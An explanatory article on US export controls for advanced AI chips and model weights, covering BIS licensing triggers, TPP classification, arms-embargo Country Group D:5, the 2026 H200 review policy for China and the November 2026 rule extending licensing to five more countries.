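# How US export rules for AI chips and models set their reach: arms-embargo status, worldwide licensing and end-use determinations

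## What makes an AI chip or model need a US export license?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls US exports of advanced AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Most goods leave the country without a license, but the most powerful AI chips often need one, depending on what the chip can do, where it is going, who is buying it and what it is for. BIS created the first control-list entries specifically for such chips in October 2022, targeting China. It has since changed several times which of those factors determine whether a chip needs a license. From January 2025 to November 2026, the EAR contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS never enforced.

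The authority to require export licenses comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act, the President may control the movement of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners, and may restrict some activities of US persons abroad, such as helping a foreign weapons program. The Commerce Secretary keeps lists of controlled items and of dangerous end uses and foreign persons, and can require licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that sets out what they cover, also cites the Act as the basis for investigations abroad, checks on a buyer before BIS issues a license, and visits after the goods arrive.

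### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR apply to three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

If an American distributor ships a rack of Nvidia H100s, chips used to train and run AI models, to a dealer in Dubai, the shipment is an export. If the dealer sells the rack to a firm in Nairobi, the sale is a reexport. If that firm later passes the rack to another firm in Nairobi, or keeps it but puts it to a different use, that is a transfer. BIS can require a license at any of these steps, including from people who never dealt with the American seller. If a shipment passes through a third country on the way, the EAR still treat it as an export to its final destination.

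The export rules are harder to apply to a customer who rents time on those chips over the internet, because the customer never takes possession of the chips and nobody ships them to the customer's country. Much of the recent rulemaking deals with this kind of remote access.

When a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export". Showing someone a design file or explaining it in conversation counts as a release if it reveals the technology. An engineer in California who walks a Chinese colleague through controlled chip designs has therefore exported technology to China. Some license requirements exclude deemed exports, so the engineer's employer still has to check whether this one needs a license.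 Letting the colleague run programs on a finished chip does not release design technology.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes it in Taiwan. A finished chip can go from the factory to a buyer elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States.

An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States or is of US origin. A foreign-made item is also covered if controlled US content makes up enough of its value, usually more than 25 percent, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. For advanced chips, the foreign direct product rule matters most. It applies based on how an item was made, regardless of its share of US content.

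There are several versions of this rule for different goods and countries. The one for advanced computing has three conditions:

1. The item is an advanced chip, a computer containing one, or certain related technology on the US control list.
2. It is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it comes from a plant where the plant itself, or a major component of it, is such a product. A major component means equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.
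3. The seller knows that the item is going to "any location worldwide".

Every shipment meets the third condition, so the rule's reach depends mainly on the second. Leading chip factories rely on American design software and manufacturing tools, and using a single essential American machine can be enough to meet that condition. In practice, it is very hard to make a chip as powerful as the H100 that the rule doesn't cover.

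If a chip is subject to the EAR, BIS has jurisdiction over it, but the seller must still check whether it needs a license. This distinction became more important in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS rescinded its worldwide license requirement for advanced chips that month but kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule. An H100 that goes from Taiwan to a German carmaker is under US jurisdiction but normally needs no license.

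### Classification and total processing performance

The seller must next find the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Sellers may classify the item themselves or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which must answer. According to the bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a seller who misclassifies an item still has to obtain any license that the correct classification requires. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99, and most can ship without a license.

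Advanced chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step in running a neural network, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula multiplies by 2 because this counts as two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length puts speeds at different bit lengths on one scale. The highest result is the chip's TPP.

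The server version of the H100, which Nvidia calls the SXM, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Advertised speeds count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the MacTOPS figure is half of that, about 494.7. The TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or roughly 15,830. It is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs twice as fast at half the bit length. The TPP calculation uses the speed for dense calculations, not the doubled speed Nvidia advertises for "sparse" ones, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

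The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set these thresholds when it rewrote the 3A090 entry. A data center chip falls in the upper tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, and the density test stops buyers from getting around the TPP limit with many small, efficient chips. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and its performance density is about 19. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some weaker data center chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, which excludes most gaming hardware.

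A factory that makes chips to another company's design may not know what they are for. When such a factory, or a firm that packages chips, ships a logic chip made with an advanced process, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that it is a 3A090.a chip for data centers unless the shipper shows otherwise. This presumption has applied since January 2025 under the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The November 2026 rule left these companies fewer ways to show otherwise when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in certain countries.

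In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry to the list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and someone would need them to run a copy. The entry covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It did not cover weights that anyone may download, because published software and information are generally outside the EAR. BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026. Model weights now have no entry of their own, but a developer can still need a license because of who would receive them or for what purpose, or because Commerce has sent the developer a notice.

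### What triggers a license requirement

For many goods, the seller looks up the reason for control in the ECCN entry and then finds the destination on a table called the Country Chart. An "X" in the cell means that the shipment needs a license. The AI chip rules have outgrown this table, and BIS has used five kinds of trigger:

- The destination. An H100 going to a hospital in Shanghai needs a license because China is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo.
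- The buyer's headquarters. An H100 going to an office in Frankfurt needs a license if the office belongs to a company whose ultimate parent is in Beijing.
- The end use or end user. A Norwegian company buying chips for a data center in Norway needs no license on the first two grounds. The seller needs one anyway if it knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company.
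- A worldwide requirement. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, the starting point was that an H100 needed a license even for Canada, and exceptions then let many shipments through.
- Notice to a single company. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China and Russia, weeks before BIS published any rule on such chips.

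The Norwegian example comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI". These triggers can overlap, and a shipment that needs no license under one may still need a license under another, so the seller has to check them all.

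### What the seller has to know

A seller needs a license to ship an H100 to Shanghai, whatever the seller believes about the buyer. End-use controls, however, usually apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Definitions of Terms* gives that word a broader meaning in the EAR than it has in ordinary speech, including an "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts. According to a post on Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, high probability is "an equal alternative to actual knowledge", and manufacturers should expect regulators to use it.

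BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or red flags, for sellers. Some are decades old: the buyer will not say what the product is for, the product does not suit the buyer's business, or the delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder. BIS added eight more in December 2024. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the additions as a way to help exporters identify risky transactions.

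A red flag obliges the seller to ask questions and get a satisfactory answer before going ahead, but it does not in itself create a license requirement. For example, a company founded three months ago might order 2,000 H100s but be unable to name the data center that will house them. The sale can proceed if the seller asks and learns that the company has leased space from a well-known operator. If the seller decides not to ask and the chips end up serving a prohibited customer, that decision becomes evidence of knowledge.

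### Requirements, exceptions and license review

News reports often say that the government has "banned" or "allowed" the sale of a chip. Those words cover three separate legal questions: whether the transaction needs a license; if so, whether an exception removes the need to apply; and, if the seller must apply, what standard BIS will use to judge the application.

A license exception is a standing permission to ship, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a license. BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing in 2023 for certain chips. Some rules contain exclusions, which narrow the requirement itself. The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia but excludes companies with a US headquarters or a US parent, as long as the seller files reports. Exceptions are generally unavailable when the requirement comes from an end-use or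 end-user control, so BIS's choice of trigger also affects how easily a seller can avoid applying for a license.

If the seller does have to apply, the license review policy determines how likely BIS is to approve the application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on the facts, and under a presumption of approval, it normally grants the license. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, one of the October 2022 controls required a license for every sale of supplies to advanced chip factories in China, with no exception available. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those to supply factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States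 or certain partner countries got case-by-case review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore change its review policy substantially without changing the license requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States for use there. Another requires the buyer to screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Sellers still had to apply for a license, and shipping the chips without one remained illegal.

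## What does arms-embargo status do in the chip rules?

The State Department decides which countries are in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list in the EAR's country tables. BIS publishes the group but copies it from State's list in section 126.1 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons and military services. State's decision about whether a country may buy American weapons therefore also affects how BIS treats that country's orders for AI chips.

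The current table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists 22 D:5 countries: Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

### Who adds and removes countries

The State Department's list includes both UN Security Council embargoes and embargoes that are US policy alone, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it removed Sri Lanka and Vietnam from Country Group D:5 in 2016. Section 126.1, as published on FindLaw, also bars arms exports to any country that the Secretary of State has found to be a state sponsor of terrorism.

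Countries are listed in section 126.1 for different reasons. In March 2021 the Secretary of State determined that the Russian government had used chemical weapons, and the State Department (2021) added Russia in response. Haiti is listed because of a UN embargo. The Security Council renewed and revised that embargo in October 2024 to support the Haitian government against armed gangs, and the State Department then rewrote Haiti's entry to match.

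Countries can leave the list by different routes too. Sri Lanka came off because of an act of Congress, and Vietnam because of a determination by the Secretary of State. A note to the EAR table makes State's list controlling wherever the two differ, so a country's removal from State's list takes effect in D:5 even before BIS updates the table. This happened with Cambodia. The White House announced on October 26, 2025 that it had lifted the arms embargo, and on November 7 the State Department (2025) published the rule that took the country out of section 126.1. BIS did not delete Cambodia's "X" from the D:5 column until February 2026, but the "X" had no effect during those three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) states that Cambodia had already left D:5 in effect, and that BIS was amending the table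 to avoid confusing exporters. A country that State adds to section 126.1 likewise joins D:5 immediately, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*.

The note refers to State's Federal Register notices, which can lag behind its announcements. On May 11, 2026, State's licensing office announced that it had ended the embargo on Ethiopia and would issue the formal rule later, as Goren and O'Casey reported in *From Denial to Due Diligence* (2026). A cautious seller would have waited for the rule before treating Ethiopia as outside D:5. State has suspended the embargo on Cyprus but kept the country on its list. The suspension it published in the Federal Register in 2025 ran through September 30, 2026, so a seller with a Cypriot customer has to check whether State has renewed it.

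### Macau and Hong Kong

The chip rules nearly always refer to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5". Macau is part of China, but it has its own row in the EAR tables, which is marked in other D columns but not in D:5. BIS therefore has to name Macau separately to treat it like the mainland.

Hong Kong is not listed separately because BIS stopped treating it as a separate destination in December 2020, after President Trump ordered an end to the territory's special status in US law. A shipment to Hong Kong now counts as a shipment to China and needs a license on the same terms. China's government still controls what crosses from Hong Kong into the mainland, so a chip in Hong Kong can count as being in China under US law and still need Beijing's permission to reach a data center in Shenzhen.

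### From a China rule to an embargo rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its October 2022 chip controls for China alone and extended them to Macau in January 2023. BIS (2023) later said their purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. It reasoned that advanced chips are used to train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of surveillance systems and advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. BIS said that China was seeking these chips as part of an effort to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

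The October 2023 rule applied the same reasoning to a whole category of countries. In the controls on supercomputers and on factories making the most advanced chips, BIS replaced China with all of D:5 and kept Macau. For the chips themselves, BIS also required a license for many countries in two other groups, D:1 and D:4.

Embargo status had its greatest effect on how BIS reviewed license applications. BIS applied a presumption of denial if the chips were going to Macau or a D:5 country, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. It generally applied a presumption of approval for other destinations that needed a license. In 2024, for example, exporting an H100 to either Vietnam or China required a license. But Vietnam had left D:5 eight years earlier and China was still in it, so a seller could expect approval for an ordinary Vietnamese customer and refusal for a Chinese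 one.

### The January 2026 change for H200-class chips

BIS changed the default for some Chinese buyers on January 15, 2026. In April 2025, the government had sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license even for the H20, a chip the company had designed for China. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could ship the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the sales.

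The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's new policy, the chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory, often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model, since the processor has to keep fetching the model's weights. The product must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

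The manufacturers' published specifications give these approximate figures:

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X, AMD's competitor to the H200, is just under the TPP limit. The B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, is well over both limits.

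A chip within the limits gets case-by-case review only if the seller also meets a long set of conditions:

- The sale must not delay any US customer's order for the seller's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips for US users.
- Sales to China and Macau must stay within the cap of half of US shipments, which BIS measures by the product's total computing power since its US launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US users, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau.
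- The chips must not be for military or military-intelligence use, including by remote customers.
- The seller must give BIS a list of intended remote customers that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass model weights trained on them to anyone whom the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
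- An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment, usually by testing a sample, to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

An application without the required certifications goes back to a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of approval.

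Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. The H200, like the H100, is made in Taiwan, and a direct shipment from there to Shanghai would still face a presumption of denial. The chips have to go to the United States first, where the laboratory can test them. They also incur a 25 percent tariff on arrival, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

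The new policy also depends on where the chips will be used. Alibaba can get case-by-case review for H200s for use in Shanghai, but if it wants the same chips for a data center in Singapore, the presumption of denial still applies because its headquarters are in China. The presumption also still applies to buyers in the other D:5 countries, so a university in Zimbabwe faces it for eight H200s even though a Chinese internet company can get case-by-case review for 75,000.

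### What BIS approved and what reached China

BIS usually has to keep license applications confidential. In November 2026, however, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of applications to sell chips to China. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals cover December 2025 through May 2026.

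EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists several of the largest, including approvals for subsidiaries:

| Chinese buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
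| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

These seven groups account for about 572,000 chips, or 65 percent of the total.

Observers disagreed about whether BIS had been strict. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, argued in comments published in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) that BIS was not simply approving everything, since it had approved about one chip in four. But that proportion is a poor measure of how carefully BIS examined the buyers, because BIS could have limited the number of chips without turning many buyers away. The number 75,000 appears seven times in the table, which suggests that BIS was capping what each buyer could get from each supplier.

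Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together received 272,000 of the approvals, or 31 percent, are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious national security review. The criticism has some merit, since BIS adopted the chip controls to slow China's military modernization. However, the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The list is also separate from the EAR's definition of a military end user, so being on it does not by itself disqualify a company.

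The reviews raised other concerns. Every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as low, according to the committee. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said Nvidia's applications named two firms he suspected of being smuggling fronts, though he did not say BIS had approved sales to them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. BIS said several agencies take part in licensing decisions, and Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and come with strict conditions.

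Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers than BIS approved. The committee's tables, dated May 11, 2026, list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped". On July 14, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His account covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

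By August ByteDance and Tencent had begun receiving H200s under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case. But most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, much of it was to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run the chips. In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On November 17 Nvidia said that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, but had stopped shipping them, for reasons it did not give.

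The stockpile and the sales figure are hard to reconcile. Sales of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would mean $4,000 each, but an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 may have been too high. Either way, Beijing's import limits were a major obstacle even after BIS had granted licenses, so the low shipment figures are weak evidence of how strict the US review was.

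### Is an arms embargo a good stand-in for AI risk?

Using D:5 has practical advantages. The list is public, and exporters were already used to checking it when BIS began controlling AI chips. This is particularly helpful to smaller companies. In comments on the October 2022 rule, one commenter warned that businesses without specialist knowledge might break the rules unknowingly or turn down lawful sales to be safe. Another argued that simpler controls are more effective.

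The list also saves BIS from judging each government itself. State, Congress or the Security Council has already made a foreign-policy decision about each country, usually with a published reason, and changes to those decisions carry over to D:5 without a new chip rule. And if the United States refuses to sell missiles to a country's army, it makes sense to also withhold chips that could help that army design its own.

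This last argument fits China and Russia much better than Haiti. China has a large military and companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models, while Haiti has neither, and the UN embargo is meant to help its government. None of the published reasons for adding or removing Russia, Haiti or Cambodia concerned what the country could do with advanced chips. State removed Cambodia because of its "diligent pursuit of peace and security", including work with the United States on defense and transnational crime. BIS acknowledged that the removal would give Cambodia a more permissive license review policy, though restrictions on military and military-intelligence uses stayed in place. State had given no public explanation for its decision on Ethiopia when Goren and O'Casey wrote, four days after the announcement.

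A defender of the list could reply that including small countries does very little harm, because few organizations in Somalia or the Central African Republic want to buy data center chips, and those that do can still apply for a license. Leaving these countries out could also give smugglers more places to set up front companies. This reply is reasonable for the poorest countries on the list, but less so for Iraq or Lebanon, where hospitals, banks and universities have ordinary uses for AI. A presumption of denial also discourages people from applying, as BIS recognized when it predicted more applications under case-by-case review, so the number of refusals would understate the harm. D:5 covers only some of the places where smugglers might operate, which is one reason to control exports to countries that aren't under an embargo.

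BIS could correct for the list's breadth by keeping the license requirement for every D:5 country but reviewing applications from low-risk ones more leniently. In January 2026 it changed its review policy within D:5, but only for China, the country whose military ambitions had led BIS to create the controls. BIS argued that the conditions on sales to China would protect US supply and keep the chips from military users. It did not explain why a buyer in Iraq or Zimbabwe that accepted the same conditions should face a harsher standard.

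The January rule also shows that BIS can use a shorter list. The requirement to name remote customers covers seven of the 22 D:5 countries, plus Macau. A shorter list can focus on the governments that worry BIS most, but BIS has to keep it up to date. If State imposed an arms embargo on another country, that country would join D:5 at once, but sellers would not have to name remote customers there until BIS amended the rule.

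## How are countries under no arms embargo brought into the rules?

BIS has extended the chip license requirement to countries under no arms embargo in two ways. In October 2023 it used two country lists already in the EAR, Country Groups D:1 and D:4. In November 2026 it named five countries directly: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Both times, the main worry was that Chinese companies would get around the controls on China by obtaining chips, or the use of chips, in other countries.

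### Country Groups D:1 and D:4

D:1 is a list of countries that raise national security concerns. It grew out of Cold War controls on communist states, and in October 2023 it still included the five Central Asian republics (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan), along with Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Laos, Mongolia and Vietnam. D:4 covers countries of concern for missile technology, such as rocket engines and guidance systems, and most of them are in the Middle East. It brought in Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

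BIS left out any country that was also in Country Group A:5 or A:6, which list partners that the United States trusts with some sensitive exports. Israel, for example, was in both D:4 and A:6, so an H100 going there needed no license, while one going to Jordan did.

Some countries, such as Cambodia, were in both D:1 and D:5. Sales of advanced chips to such a country still need a license after its embargo ends.

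BIS generally applied a presumption of approval outside D:5, so a hospital in Almaty could expect to get its H100s, but the seller first had to tell BIS who the buyer was and what the chips were for. This let BIS look for front companies in Kazakhstan without refusing chips to the whole country.

The two lists only partly suited this purpose. Central Asia borders China, and Dubai is a major transshipment hub, so there was some reason to check sales to both. But Malaysia and Singapore were on neither list, so a dealer there could buy the same chips without a license.

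The AI Diffusion Rule formally replaced this arrangement in January 2025, but BIS never enforced it and continued to license chips for the Gulf. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored the earlier requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5.

### How Gulf licenses became a bargain

The largest Gulf orders led to negotiations between governments, despite the presumption of approval. In August 2023, two months before the new rule, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to get licenses for some customers in the Middle East. American officials were worried about G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, because it used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese companies. G42 sold those investments and agreed to remove the equipment. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement that gave both governments security assurances.

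When President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the Emirates promised to pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to strengthen their rules against diversion.

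The licenses came months after the preliminary agreement and were smaller. Microsoft said that in September 2025 Commerce had allowed it to ship the Emirates chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s. In November 2025 Commerce authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, if they met security and reporting requirements. The amount authorized for G42 was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the preliminary agreement.

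The presumption of approval had not entitled either company to a license by any particular date, and BIS can attach conditions to the licenses it grants. This gave the US government leverage to ask for things that had little to do with diversion. For example, the government may want Emirati money for a data center in Texas for economic reasons, but unlike security requirements at a data center in Abu Dhabi, that money cannot help prevent chips from being diverted.

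David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that refusing to sell AI chips to Gulf countries would push them toward Chinese suppliers. He also said smuggling would be easy to detect because server racks are large and heavy, and an inspector could count them. Counting would work well against the theft of whole racks, but it would not show whether a Chinese company was renting the chips over the internet. The November 2026 rule addresses such rentals through a separate control on data centers.

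### The license requirement for five more countries

The new requirement covers advanced chips and the computers containing them, which the EAR already controlled, plus related software and technology. It applies to transfers within the five countries as well as shipments from abroad. A data center in Johor, Malaysia, now needs a license to sell its used H100s to another Malaysian company.

BIS reviews the applications case by case, taking US national security interests into account (Lucas, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*, 2026). This is less favorable than the presumption of approval BIS adopted for Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia in 2023. The change is greatest for Singapore, which in 2023 was in Country Group A:6, one of the two groups of trusted partners.

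A requirement based on destination is also easier to enforce than one based on end use. Suppose a dealer in Bangkok buys 500 H100s and sends them on to Shenzhen. Before November 2026, the American seller broke the rules only if it had knowledge of the dealer's plan. Now it breaks them simply by shipping without a license.

**US-headquartered companies.** Under the exclusion for companies with a US headquarters or parent, the seller files monthly reports instead of applying for a license, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Google can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without waiting for BIS to approve a license. A Malaysian university has to apply for one, as does a German carmaker's Malaysian subsidiary, even though its parent could buy the same chips in Germany without a license.

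The rule has a savings clause that, under certain conditions, gives qualifying shipments already en route 30 days to finish under the old rules. A buyer whose chips were still in a warehouse when the rule took effect on November 19 has to apply, even if it had already paid for them.

The Secretary of Commerce can extend the requirement to any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, and neither has to consent. For D:5, by contrast, State's list controls which countries are included. If BIS closes off dealers in Malaysia and smugglers set up new ones in the Philippines, the Secretary can extend the requirement there without waiting for a change in arms-embargo policy.

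### Why these five countries?

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but elsewhere in the same document it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, because a country can be riskier than most and still be safe enough to trade with. Which standard applies will matter if the Secretary considers adding more countries.

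By July 2025 Washington was preparing license requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. Malaysia responded that month by requiring its own permits for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips. The Lowy Institute's *Thailand's semiconductor plan has a Washington problem* calls the region, including Thailand, "a consistent source of leakage" and attributes this to governments' limited ability to enforce complex export controls, though it credits Malaysia with serious efforts to improve. Investigators have found smuggling operations in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the Lowy Institute's *Southeast Asia's semiconductor lifeline under threat amid regional rivalry*.

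Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has since supplied some evidence for the American position. On December 1 he told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked the United States for the importers' names, according to *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026). If Malaysia doesn't know which companies have the chips, it cannot easily tell when some go missing. The new US rule should give Washington much better records, because sellers must either apply for a license or report their sales to American companies, but those records will help Malaysian inspectors only if Washington shares them.

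The case for including Brazil is much less clear. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complains that the rule groups the country with four Southeast Asian hubs and "never explains why". It suggests that the most likely reason is a large data center under construction at the northeastern port of Pecém, planned by TikTok, the video app founded by China's ByteDance.

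If Pecém is the reason, a license requirement for all of Brazil is an indirect way to deal with it. Chips sold to ByteDance already need a license anywhere in the world because of where the company is headquartered. The November 2026 rule's data-center provision covers large-scale rentals to Chinese companies, except computing for commercial recommendation systems. Listing Brazil mainly adds a check on everyone else who buys chips there, including universities with no connection to the port. BIS might defend this as a precaution because smuggling is easier to hide in a large chip market, but that argument would apply to many countries that are not on the list.

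It is also unclear who chose the five. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented in their experience.

### What happens to countries that tolerate evasion

In the rule, Commerce warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Such a country could face import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also temporarily ban particular foreign companies or people from receiving US exports, or add them to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license for goods others can buy freely.

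The threat of import restrictions could matter more than the chip rules to countries that sell a lot to the United States. It also pressures governments to police a US regulation they had no part in writing. Commerce has considerable discretion, because a government that lacks the staff or records to stop smuggling can look to US officials much like one that tolerates it.

### How Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil responded

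Two Singapore ministries said on November 17 that they were studying the measure and talking to the affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore were using their chips, and promised firm action against any that used Singapore to get around export controls, Tham reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026).

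By November 18, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to advanced American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Singapore may therefore end up negotiating its access to chips, as the Gulf states did. It has less need to offer new investment if its main selling point is reliable data center inspections.

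Malaysia has more at stake, having attracted nearly US$100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion. Some of these projects depend on demand from Chinese AI companies, Mustaffa reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The data-center provision threatens those projects more than the country requirement does, because they would have trouble keeping their customers even if BIS licensed the chips.

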